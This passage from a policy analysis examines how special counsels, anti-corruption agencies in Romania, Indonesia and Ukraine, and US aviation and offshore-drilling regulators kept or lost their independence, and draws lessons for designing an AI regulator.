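Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed Jack Smith as special counsel in November 2022, and Smith charged Trump in two cases, one of them for keeping classified documents at his Mar-a-Lago home. Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed the documents case in 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment Based on Appointments Clause Violation*). She held that no statute let an attorney general give an outsider such powers, and that Smith had no right to the standing fund that paid him. She was the first federal judge to find a special prosecutor's appointment unconstitutional, according to Just Security's *Judge Cannon Finds Special Counsel Unconstitutional in Trump Classified Documents Case*. A federal appeals court in Washington had upheld special counsel Robert Mueller's appointment in 2019.

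No higher court has decided who was right. A later order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) records that Smith asked to drop the appeal against Trump after the November 2024 election. Trump's Justice Department then abandoned the rest of the appeal. After Congress let the 1978 law expire, special counsels depended on general hiring statutes, and a single judge was able to end a major prosecution on that ground.

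Cannon has also blocked the part of Smith's final report that covers the documents. She made the ban permanent in February 2026, and an appeals court will hear a challenge on 12 January 2027, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *United States v. Trump*. She called Smith's decision to write the report a "brazen stratagem" to evade her ruling. Litman (2026), in *Putting Jack Smith's Report Back Under Wraps*, replies that the regulations required Smith to write it. Cannon's view has some logic if Smith's appointment was void from the start. The Justice Department now agrees with Trump that the report should stay secret, so only outside groups are arguing for its release.

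People who investigate a politician may be investigated themselves if that politician returns to power. In November 2026 the Justice Department assigned a Los Angeles prosecutor to examine the FBI's 2022 search of Mar-a-Lago, as Deese (2026) reports in *DOJ taps Los Angeles federal prosecutor to investigate Mar-a-Lago raid*. The search took place before Jack Smith's appointment as special counsel.

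### Would limits have saved the law?

The record suggests that an office whose head is hard to fire needs limits on scope to keep its political support. The case for limits on time and money is weaker. Five of the 20 investigations accounted for 88% of the spending, so a $10 million cap would have affected only those five, but one of them was a success. Arlin Adams and his successor spent more than eight years and $29.4 million investigating corruption in Reagan's housing department, and obtained 11 guilty pleas and six convictions, one of which a court reversed. Their inquiry kept to its subject and caused much less political anger than Starr's, although it helped that Reagan had already left office.

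Strict deadlines would also give suspects a strong reason to delay, since they would know that the prosecutor had to stop after, say, two years. A yearly review is safer, but the law required the judges to review only whether the prosecutor's work was finished. They should also have considered whether the remaining work was worth doing.

Limits on prosecutors also can't guarantee political support. Mueller worked under all the controls in the 1999 rules, and most Republicans still came to see his inquiry as a partisan attack. Many Republicans were glad to see the independent counsel law lapse in 1992, when it was being used mainly against a Republican administration, but little more than a year later party leaders were demanding a Whitewater prosecutor. Tighter limits would have removed some good reasons for opposing the law, but politicians would still have judged it largely by who was under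 investigation.

Scalia's complaint about incentives applies less to a permanent AI regulator, which has many companies to watch and must choose which to investigate. It would apply fully to a special investigator appointed by Congress to examine one developer after an accident. The law creating that post could limit the investigation to the accident and require a separate appointment for anything else. It could also require an outside panel to decide each year whether the remaining work justified its cost.

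## Anti-corruption prosecutors in Romania, Indonesia and Ukraine

Romania, Indonesia and Ukraine created permanent bodies to pursue corrupt politicians, unlike American independent counsels, who each investigated one affair and then closed their office. Each body brought cases against people at the top of government, and politicians in each country then tried to bring the body under control.

### Prosecutors and corruption in 78 countries

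Politicians have less to fear from taking bribes if they can tell the prosecutor to look away. To test whether independent prosecutors reduce corruption, van Aaken, Feld and Voigt (2010), in *Do Independent Prosecutors Deter Political Corruption?*, collected data on 78 countries and built two indices that run from 0 to 1:

- **Formal independence** draws on up to 21 questions about the law, such as who can remove senior prosecutors, how long they serve, and whether a minister can give them orders in a particular case.
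- **Actual independence** draws on up to seven questions about what happened. They include how many prosecutors lost their posts against their will in the 1990s, how often the laws on prosecuting members of the government had changed since 1960, and whether prosecutors' pay and budgets had kept up with inflation.

Countries whose prosecutors were more independent in practice had less corruption among officials. Independence in law had a slightly negative correlation with independence in practice (−0.21), so countries with more protective laws tended to interfere with prosecutors a little more.

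*What Makes Prosecutors Independent?*, a follow-up by Voigt and Wulf, offers the explanation that countries with serious corruption may adopt model laws because foreign donors and lenders ask for them, and then change little in practice. Countries that had reformed their criminal justice systems since 1990 averaged 0.52 for formal independence, while the others averaged 0.42. A protective law may therefore be a sign that a country already had a corruption problem, which would hide any good the law did.

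The link between actual independence and low corruption is also hard to interpret. Independent prosecutors may deter corruption, but honest politicians have little reason to fire prosecutors. A free press could encourage both honesty and independence. Voigt and Wulf found that a 10-point rise on a 100-point scale of press freedom was associated with a rise of about 0.1 in actual independence, while formal independence had no reliable effect. They also found more actual independence in countries where members of parliament are immune from prosecution. That kind of independence is not worth much, since politicians can safely leave alone prosecutors who can't charge them.

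Brazil provides better evidence about cause, because its state audit courts assign cases to auditors at random. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* reports that auditors appointed by politicians with few constraints punished lawbreaking politicians less often than career officials did, especially when the politician belonged to the auditor's own party. Strict professional requirements for appointees did not fully remove this leniency. At least in these courts, insulating auditors from politicians made them more willing to punish politicians who broke the law.

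### Romania: a minister removes the chief prosecutor

Romania set up its National Anticorruption Directorate in the early 2000s, when it was trying to join the European Union. The justice minister proposed the chief prosecutor, a council that manages the careers of judges and prosecutors gave its opinion, and the president made the appointment. The chief prosecutor served a three-year term, renewable once. Removal followed the same procedure, and the law listed the kinds of poor management that could justify it.

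Laura Codruța Kövesi became chief prosecutor of Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate in May 2013. Over the next five years the directorate sent 68 senior politicians to court, including 14 current or former ministers and 53 members of parliament, and 37 of the 68 had received final sentences by the time she left, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s anticorruption department sends 68 officials to court in 5 years* (2018). In 2015 alone the directorate indicted more than 1,250 people, including, by its own count, a prime minister and five ministers. The prime minister, Victor Ponta, was later acquitted.

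Romania's new government took office in January 2017 and within weeks issued an emergency ordinance that decriminalised some abuse of office causing losses below about €44,000. Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the ruling party, was himself facing a charge of abuse of office. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the government withdrew the ordinance within days. In June 2018 parliament passed dozens of changes to criminal procedure that made prosecutors' work harder, as Tipping Point's *Divide and conquer* describes.

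By then the justice minister, Tudorel Toader, was trying to remove Kövesi. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kövesi v. Romania* (2020) describes how he did it:

- In February 2018 he sent the judicial council a report on her management. It spent twelve pages on her public statements, many of them criticisms of the government's plans.
- The council's prosecutors heard both sides, found no evidence of poor management and rejected the proposal by a majority.
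- President Klaus Iohannis refused to sign the removal order.
- The prime minister took the dispute to Romania's Constitutional Court. It ruled in May 2018, with three judges dissenting, that the president could check only whether the minister had followed the procedure, and ordered him to sign. He did so on 9 July.

Romanian law seemed to require a good reason and to involve three separate authorities. After the Constitutional Court's ruling, the minister's opinion was enough. Kövesi was not a party to that case and could not defend herself in it. She could have asked an administrative court to review the president's order, but that court could check only formalities, such as the signature and the existence of a proposal, and not whether the minister's accusations were true.

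In May 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Romania had violated the right of Laura Codruța Kövesi, its former chief anti-corruption prosecutor, to have access to a court. It also found that the government had violated her freedom of expression by removing her after she criticised its reforms, and that this could deter other prosecutors from joining debates about such reforms. Six years later the US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about access to the courts in Lisa Cook's case.

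The European judgment came almost a year after Kövesi's second term would have ended, so it mainly benefits her successors. Under a 2022 law, Romanian prosecutors can challenge a removal in court and get their jobs back if they win, according to the Council of Europe's *Kövesi v. Romania*.

Kövesi faced another attack in 2019, when she was a candidate to lead the new European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. A recently created Romanian unit for investigating judges and prosecutors accused her of bribery and abuse of office and barred her from leaving the country. Romania's highest court lifted the ban within days, and she got the European post for a non-renewable seven-year term. *Laura Kovesi îşi încheie azi mandatul la conducerea Parchetului European* (Ionescu, 2026) reports that when her term ended in October 2026, she warned that politicians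 might slowly kill the office for doing its job.

The effect of Kövesi's removal on the Romanian directorate is less clear. Courts convicted 713 of its defendants in 2017 and 584 in 2018, according to the National Anticorruption Directorate, and 422 in 2019, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *DNA 2019 report number of defendants with final sentences in courts declines*. But corruption trials take years, so most of those verdicts probably came from cases opened under Kövesi. Dragnea himself went to prison in May 2019. In 2021 the directorate prosecuted two ministers, a former prime minister and seven members of parliament, according to a newsletter from IAACA (2022), an international association of anti-corruption agencies. The directorate still charged powerful people after Kövesi's removal, although some investigations may have been quietly dropped.

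### Indonesia: parliament takes over the whole agency

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) had much broader independence. Under a 2002 law, parliament chose its five commissioners for four-year terms from a list supplied by the president. The KPK hired its own staff, tapped phones without asking a judge, and ran its own prosecutions. It could not drop a case once it had formally named a suspect, a rule meant to stop suspects from buying their way out.

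The KPK used these powers against very senior people. *Corruption Eradication in Indonesia* (Meilasari-Sugiana, Endro and Negara, 2024) lists some of those the KPK sent to prison, including a deputy governor of the central bank, a party chairman, and Setya Novanto, the speaker of parliament, who was sentenced to 15 years. In a 2008 survey, the public trusted the KPK more than the police, the attorney general's office or the Supreme Court.

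The police were the first to retaliate against the KPK. In 2009 they detained two of its deputy chairmen while it was investigating a senior detective. In 2015 the KPK named a police general, Budi Gunawan, as a suspect, which kept him from becoming national police chief. The police then named the KPK's chairman and a deputy as suspects in unrelated older matters. The attorney general dropped both cases after a public outcry, but the president had already suspended the two men, and they never returned to their posts. In 2017 attackers threw acid in the face of Novel Baswedan, a leading KPK investigator, and blinded him in one eye. A court later convicted two police officers of the attack.

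Parliament moved against the KPK in 2019. About two dozen of its members were or had been targets of the KPK, according to Indonesia at Melbourne's *Amendments spell disaster for the KPK*. A new law made the KPK part of the executive and turned its employees into civil servants. It also allowed the KPK to drop cases and required approval for wiretaps from a new supervisory council, whose first members the president could pick directly. RSIS (2019), a Singapore research school, describes student protests in several cities, to which the authorities responded with troops and tear gas. The law still took effect that October.

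Turning staff into civil servants gave the KPK's new leaders a way to remove employees. Staff had to pass a civics test that included questions about their political and religious views. Of about 1,350 people, 75 failed, including Baswedan, and the KPK dismissed 57 of them in September 2021. Another 38 had already left in 2020, disappointed by the new law and the changes at the agency.

The KPK's activity fell sharply at first and then recovered:

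| Year | Cases investigated | Sting operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 200 | 30 |
| 2019 | 145 | 21 |
| 2020 | 91 | 7 |
| 2021 | 108 | |
| 2022 | 120 | |
| 2023 | 161 | |

The case numbers come from Meilasari-Sugiana and colleagues, and the numbers of stings from The Jakarta Post's *KPK praised for top level arrests but activists demand more* (2020). The new law probably explains part of the drop. Verfassungsblog's *Reinstating Corruption* reports that the new leaders also ended 36 investigations in their second month. But both counts were already falling before the law had been in force for a year, and the pandemic disrupted work in 2020. The 2023 figure was higher than in any earlier year except 2018. One reason may be a 2021 ruling by Indonesia's Constitutional Court, which kept the KPK in the executive but removed the need for the council's permission.

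Expert opinion did not recover. The local branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, scored the KPK's independence at 83% in 2019 and 28% in 2023 (Saptohutomo, 2023, *KPK's independence, integrity and performance plummet after 2019 KPK Law revisions*). Its score for detecting and investigating corruption fell from 89% to 61%. Some of the drop in independence was automatic, because the KPK lost points for becoming part of the executive. The investigation score is more informative, but it still depends on the judgement of about a hundred experts and officials who knew about the new law.

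### Ukraine: a law that lasted nine days

Ukraine created its anti-corruption bodies after the 2014 revolution, under pressure from the EU and the IMF. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau investigates senior officials, a specialised prosecutor's office takes the cases to court, and a separate anti-corruption court has tried them since 2019. The bureau's director serves one seven-year term and can be dismissed only on grounds listed in law. The government chooses the director from a shortlist drawn up by a six-member panel. Ukraine's foreign partners propose three of the panel's members, and a candidate needs support from at least two of those three to be shortlisted.

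The bureau pursued powerful people, though many of its biggest cases were still in court in 2025. In 2023 it arrested the head of the Supreme Court over an alleged bribe of $2.7 million. In June 2025 it charged a deputy prime minister, Oleksiy Chernyshov, who was close to President Volodymyr Zelensky. It was also secretly investigating Timur Mindich, a co-owner of the television studio that Zelensky founded.

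On 21 July 2025 the security service and other agencies carried out dozens of searches of the bureau's staff and accused some of them of links to Russia. One of the detectives they detained had worked on the Mindich investigation. The next day parliament added new clauses to an unrelated criminal procedure bill and passed it with 263 votes, and Zelensky signed it that evening. The law let the prosecutor general, a presidential nominee, take cases away from the bureau, give its detectives binding instructions and close investigations of senior officials.

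The heads of the bureau and the specialised prosecutor's office kept their jobs, their fixed terms and their protection from removal, but this would have mattered little if someone else could close their cases.

The first large anti-government protests since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 began in Kyiv the same night. European leaders warned that the law endangered Ukraine's application to join the EU. On 25 July the EU said it would hold back €1.5 billion of a planned €4.5 billion payment. The formal reason was that Ukraine had missed earlier reform targets, including the appointment of more anti-corruption judges, but the decision showed that the EU was prepared to withhold money. Zelensky had already proposed a new bill, and on 31 July parliament restored the two bodies' independence by 331 votes to none.

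The bureau soon used that independence. In November 2025 it alleged that Mindich had led a scheme to take about $100 million in kickbacks from contractors of Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Mindich had left the country shortly before. Parliament dismissed the justice and energy ministers, and Andriy Yermak, the president's powerful chief of staff, resigned the day investigators searched his home. In early 2026 the bureau also charged Yulia Tymoshenko, an opposition leader and former prime minister, with offering bribes to legislators, and the former energy minister Herman Halushchenko with money laundering. Both deny the charges. Under the July law, the prosecutor general could have taken over the Energoatom investigation before it became public.

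### How politicians disarm investigators

| Method | Romania | Indonesia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the head | Kövesi, 2018 | Two commissioners suspended, 2015 | Not tried in July 2025 |
| Rewriting the law | Weaker criminal law and procedure, 2017–18 | KPK moved into the executive, 2019 | Prosecutor general given control of cases, 2025 |
| Reclassifying staff | Not tried | Staff made civil servants and tested, 2019–21 | Not tried |
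| Prosecuting investigators | Kövesi, 2019 | KPK leaders, 2009 and 2015 | Bureau detectives, 2025 |

The most obvious way to weaken an anti-corruption body is to remove its head, but that leaves the staff and their cases in place. A good statute can make removal harder by letting the head challenge the reasons for it in court. Rewriting the law does more lasting damage, and a statute can't prevent parliament from doing that. The body could be put in the constitution, though Voigt and Wulf found less actual independence in countries whose constitutions mention the prosecution service. This may be another case of troubled countries passing more protective laws.

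Reclassifying staff gets less attention because it looks like routine administration. It can remove the people who know the cases while the agency keeps its name, its powers and much of its budget. A government could do the same to an AI regulator by moving its technical staff into a ministry and making them reapply for their jobs.

Charging anti-corruption investigators with crimes obstructs their work even if the charges fail, because a suspended commissioner can't run a case. This tactic usually requires another agency controlled by the government or a hostile police force. An AI regulator whose staff handle classified information would be vulnerable to it, because an accusation of leaking could take years to disprove. Suspending officials automatically when they are charged makes the tactic much easier, so it would be better to let an independent judge decide whether a suspension is necessary.

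### Why Ukraine's bodies survived

Ukraine's protests were important, but Indonesia had large protests too and its law survived. The clearest difference is that Ukraine urgently needed support from outsiders who cared about its anti-corruption bodies. Foreign money paid for most of its non-military spending during the war, and the EU required progress against corruption as a condition of membership. Two countries are too few to separate the effects of protest, money and the hope of joining the EU. The protesters and the EU probably also strengthened each other, since many Ukrainians saw the law as a threat to their European future.

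Romania's experience suggests that the influence the EU gains by offering membership weakens over time. The prospect of membership helped to create the anti-corruption directorate, but Romania had been a member for eleven years when its government removed Kövesi. The EU could criticise the removal but could no longer refuse to let Romania in.

Foreign members of selection panels help before a crisis by making it harder to install a loyal director, much as outside scrutiny weakened governments' tendency to appoint friendly central bank governors. The cabinet still chose the bureau's current director, Semen Kryvonos, from three finalists, and critics worried that he was too close to the government. But his bureau went on to investigate the president's circle. Because the government could not easily replace him, it had to attack the bureau through a public vote, which gave opponents something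 to protest against.

The panels also need outside support. In July 2025 the Ukrainian cabinet refused to appoint the candidate a similar panel had chosen to lead the Economic Security Bureau, a separate agency that investigates financial crime. It appointed the candidate in August after pressure from lenders and business groups.

A small country could copy some of this for AI, for example by giving foreign experts seats on the panel that selects its regulator's head. But the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, does not depend on a foreign lender or need to join an organization that could impose such a condition. Outside guarantors also have their own interests. A government whose companies sell AI services abroad might care more about their market access than about whether a foreign regulator can punish them.

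### When the prosecutors are accused of abuse

Politicians under investigation often say that prosecutors are biased. Dragnea told a rally in 2018 that Romania's prosecutors fabricated cases and threatened witnesses. Kövesi replied that courts had acquitted only 10% to 12% of the directorate's defendants over five years, according to the Regional Anti-Corruption Initiative's *Romania, Laura Codruta Kovesi*. That rate suggests that most cases were not baseless, but it can't show whether prosecutors ignored other equally guilty politicians.

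Some criticisms of the directorate were justified. About a quarter of its cases in 2016 concerned abuse of office, according to Romania Insider's *Almost 1,300 people indicted for corruption in Romania in 2016*. The offence was so broad that it could cover an official who made a bad decision without taking a bribe. The Constitutional Court narrowed it in 2016, and Kövesi said that prosecutors closed 245 cases as a result. The court later ruled that the directorate had seriously overstepped its powers by investigating how the government adopted the 2017 ordinance. In 2019 it found that secret cooperation agreements between prosecutors and the domestic intelligence service were unconstitutional.

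In Indonesia the suspicion of bias grew after the KPK lost its independence. Meilasari-Sugiana and colleagues report that it tended to charge minor local politicians from the president's party, the PDI-P, while pursuing prominent figures from parties it regarded as opponents. There were exceptions, such as the KPK's 2020 arrest of the social affairs minister, Juliari Batubara, a PDI-P member.

The case of Hasto Kristiyanto, the PDI-P's secretary-general, is harder to explain without political influence. In January 2020 KPK investigators failed to search the party's headquarters in a bribery case. The KPK named Hasto as a suspect in that case only in December 2024, after the party had fallen out with President Joko Widodo and two months after he left office. A court convicted Hasto in July 2025, and the new president, Prabowo Subianto, granted him an amnesty within days. Hasto may well have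 been guilty, but the timing suggests that his protection depended on his party's relations with those in power.

The investigators can be corrupt too. In 2023 the police accused the KPK's chairman, Firli Bahuri, of extorting money from a minister the KPK was investigating. *The Independence of Prosecutors and Government Accountability* (Gutmann and Voigt, 2019) found that independent prosecutors are more likely to pursue officials who commit crimes, but that this seems to depend on how accountable the prosecutors themselves are.

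Ukraine splits anti-corruption work between an investigative bureau and a prosecutor's office, so each can check the other to some extent. In 2018 the bureau's detectives hid a microphone in the fish tank of the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Nazar Kholodnytsky, and accused him of tipping off suspects and interfering in cases. A disciplinary commission severely reprimanded him but let him keep his job, which he held until 2020.

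## Aviation and offshore drilling safety regulators in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether new aircraft are safe to fly. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) oversaw offshore oil drilling until 2010. Both agencies knew far less about the technology than the companies they regulated, and most AI regulators are in the same position. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers.

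Neither regulator's head had much legal protection against dismissal. The FAA administrator needs Senate confirmation and serves a five-year term, but the president can end it early. The Interior Secretary chose the MMS director without a Senate vote. Still, neither disaster happened after a troublesome head was dismissed. The problems were mostly in what the regulators knew and who did their work.

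### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

US law lets the FAA hand certification work to qualified people outside the agency. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, who dealt directly with an FAA contact. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an experienced manufacturer choose and manage these people itself.

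About 1,500 Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers handled much of their contact with the agency. The FAA office overseeing them had about 42 staff, or one for every 36 representatives.

The FAA was supposed to delegate low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

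### What the FAA knew about the flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

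The House committee's documents show how little of this reached the right people at the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
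- In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Calling it new, they noted, might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group agreed without knowing about the change.

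Boeing's lawyer told the committee that the 2013 meeting had decided only to keep the name MCAS. The meeting record supports this for the name's use inside the company, but it also includes a plan to describe the software differently to outsiders.

The FAA made serious mistakes of its own. Key certification engineers did not know about the redesign, although the agency's test pilots did because they took part in the test flights, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The agency had also planned to review MCAS itself but later handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). FAA engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash.

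An audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so stricter compliance would not have been enough. For example, no rule required the representatives to report the simulator result.

### Pressure on representatives and overruled engineers

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Among respondents, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the programme later told the House committee that they knew about the survey but did not see pressure as a significant problem.

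In a survey of FAA safety staff finished in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the service that certifies aircraft thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

The committee also found specific cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers:

| Issue | What FAA engineers advised | What managers did | What happened next |
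|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium batteries on the 787 | Enclose them in steel | Left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who required no enclosure | Two battery failures in January 2013 led the FAA to ground the 787, and it then required a vented steel container |
| Rudder cable on the 737 MAX | Protect it better in case an engine broke apart | Accepted Boeing's design in 2017 against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials | The cable played no part in the two crashes |
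| Lightning protection on the 787 | Keep copper foil on the wings | Approved its removal in March 2019, a week after the FAA's Boeing office had refused | Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil |

Managers are entitled to overrule engineers, who can be too cautious. The battery case is the most damaging because the engineer turned out to be right. In the rudder case, the committee's main complaint was that managers never persuasively answered the engineers' concerns.

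Republicans as well as Democrats criticized the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress rewrote the delegation rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative individually, and representatives may speak directly to the agency. A company breaks the law if it puts undue pressure on them or gives them duties that conflict with their certification work. Before the FAA delegates the safety review of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

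On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for repairs and put it back without its four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines or manufacturers, mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers. It also found that Federal Aviation Administration inspections had failed to deal with repeated problems in how Boeing recorded the removal of parts.

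The accident resulted from a manufacturing failure, while the 2020 law dealt mostly with design. But an expert panel set up under the law reported the next month that the representatives were still exposed to retaliation. Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganizing their management, but the company could still affect their salaries and their place in the order of layoffs.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Legal protection may have helped the representative to object, but it evidently did not stop the employee from applying pressure.

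The FAA's fines are probably too small to change Boeing's behaviour. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA investigations, after making more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. In 2021 it paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included undue pressure on representatives, as HSToday reported. The FAA's power to limit production is a much stronger sanction. After the door-plug accident, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025.

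The criminal case against Boeing brought a larger penalty but no conviction. The Department of Justice charged the company in 2021 with deceiving the FAA's pilot-training group. Boeing avoided prosecution through a $2.5 billion settlement, most of it compensation to airlines. In 2024, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. A new agreement in May 2025 let Boeing avoid prosecution again, as OPB (2025) reported, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

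### One agency for oil money and safety

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. Strict safety enforcement could therefore delay the drilling that brought in the money.

The Interior Department's inspector general documented close ties between Minerals Management Service staff and the oil industry. A 2008 investigation covered a Colorado office that sold oil the government had taken in place of cash royalties. About a third of the office's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and some had used drugs or had sexual relationships with company employees. A May 2010 report on safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, found that companies had treated them to meals, hunting and fishing trips, and a college football game. One inspector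 inspected a company four times while negotiating a job with it, and found no violations.

The local manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Most of the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. MMS therefore had inspectors who understood the equipment, but they were often inspecting friends and former colleagues.

Neither office had approved the well that the Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP, so the gifts do not explain the disaster. The failures there were more ordinary:

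- An MMS engineer approved BP's drilling permit without checking for proof that the blowout preventer, the emergency device on the seabed, could cut through the drill pipe. The rules required that proof.
- MMS approved BP's plan for an unusually deep cement plug on the day it received the request.
- No federal rule required the pressure test that workers misread hours before the explosion, or explained how to interpret it.

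A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that MMS's revenue role had taken priority over safety and that its staff lacked the training and resources to oversee deep-water drilling. The agency had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Split up, then merged again

The Interior Secretary ordered MMS to be split up in May 2010, weeks after the explosion. By late 2011, three separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. The commission also wanted the head of the safety agency to have a fixed term, but Congress never wrote the fixed term or the split into law.

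On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety agencies into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stays separate, so the merger does not fully recreate MMS. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* explains that the two agencies had duplicate management and already shared offices. It also says that company mistakes were the main causes of the 2010 disaster and that the safety rules adopted since remain in force. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), also saw the merger as a long-discussed efficiency measure, not a response to oil industry pressure.

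Companies made the fatal mistakes on the rig, as the department says, but a safety regulator exists to catch such mistakes. The order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The same director is now responsible for leasing more seabed and for stopping unsafe drilling on it. In *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026), critics say the change reverses a central reform. A secretary's order had separated leasing from safety enforcement, so a later secretary could end the separation without a vote in Congress. A legislature that wants to keep AI safety enforcement out of a ministry that promotes the AI industry should require the separation by statute.

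A statute may not change an agency's habits. In 1996 Congress removed most of the FAA's duty to promote aviation, but in 2020 many of the FAA's safety staff still thought their leaders worried too much about the industry's business goals.

### Capture, or too few engineers?

The House committee called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss's strict standard for capture also requires evidence that the industry intended the failure and helped to cause it.

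The FAA's handling of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, is poor evidence of regulatory capture. Boeing clearly wanted less scrutiny, but it misled the FAA about MCAS, which it would have had little need to do if it already controlled the agency. Thin staffing also explains a good deal. The FAA's Boeing office had about two dozen engineers, some of them new to the work, to cover all the company's airliners.

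The cases of the overruled engineers fit the definition better. The engineers had understood the problems and told their managers, so a lack of expertise cannot explain why they were overruled. In the lightning case, Boeing appealed and got the decision reversed within a week. A lack of staff might explain part of it, since one FAA employee complained that managers had delegated a safety assessment because the agency couldn't keep up with Boeing's deliveries. Overall, the evidence points to weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

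The closest case to capture at MMS was the inspector who was negotiating a job, but this was one person in one office. The industry also tried to influence policy. When MMS proposed in 2009 to make safety-management plans compulsory, BP and other companies objected, and the rule became final only after the disaster. But openly opposing a rule is legitimate, and MMS had at least proposed this one. Poor training and missing rules are enough to explain why MMS approved BP's well.

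These causes need different remedies. Hiring more engineers does not help much if managers ignore them, and banning gifts would not have helped the FAA learn that Boeing had redesigned MCAS.

### Making delegation less dangerous

Defenders of delegation argue that regulators have no realistic alternative. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Regulators in other countries delegate too. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were already approving most of the certification work on their own aircraft.

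That record is a good argument for keeping some delegation, though it is less informative about how the system copes with unfamiliar technology. An AI regulator will probably also need developers to run many of their own tests. The two agencies' experience suggests several ways to make this safer.

Employees who act for the regulator need a separate reporting line and direct access to the regulator. Managers responsible for launching the product should not set these employees' pay or decide which of them to lay off. The company should also need the regulator's approval to dismiss them.

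Boeing was able to treat MCAS as part of an older system, and an AI developer could similarly present a much more capable model as a minor update. A rule could require developers to report changes and undergo a new review whenever a model's test results or capabilities change by a set amount, whatever they call the product.

Managers who overrule safety staff should have to answer the staff's objections in writing and send a copy to an inspector general. This would make bad decisions easier to find before an accident, though it would not prevent them.

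After 2010, Congress let the Interior Department pay offshore engineers and geologists more. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that the department was still struggling to compete with oil company salaries. The pay gap between regulators and industry is likely to be wider for AI researchers.

The evidence on the revolving door is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2014 study by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for industry when enforcement was heavy. This pattern is hard to explain as a reward for leniency, and suggests that banks were hiring people who understood strict rules. An official who hopes for an industry job may therefore want to appear either helpful to firms or tough on them.

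Cooling-off periods, which restrict what officials can do for industry after they leave, seem to affect behaviour. One US restriction applies only to officials paid above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that unusually many federal salaries were just below that threshold. In agencies with broad powers over well-paying industries, about a third of the regulators near the threshold appeared to give up pay to avoid the restriction. Those regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. A restriction for an AI regulator should depend on the official's duties, because staff can avoid a salary threshold.

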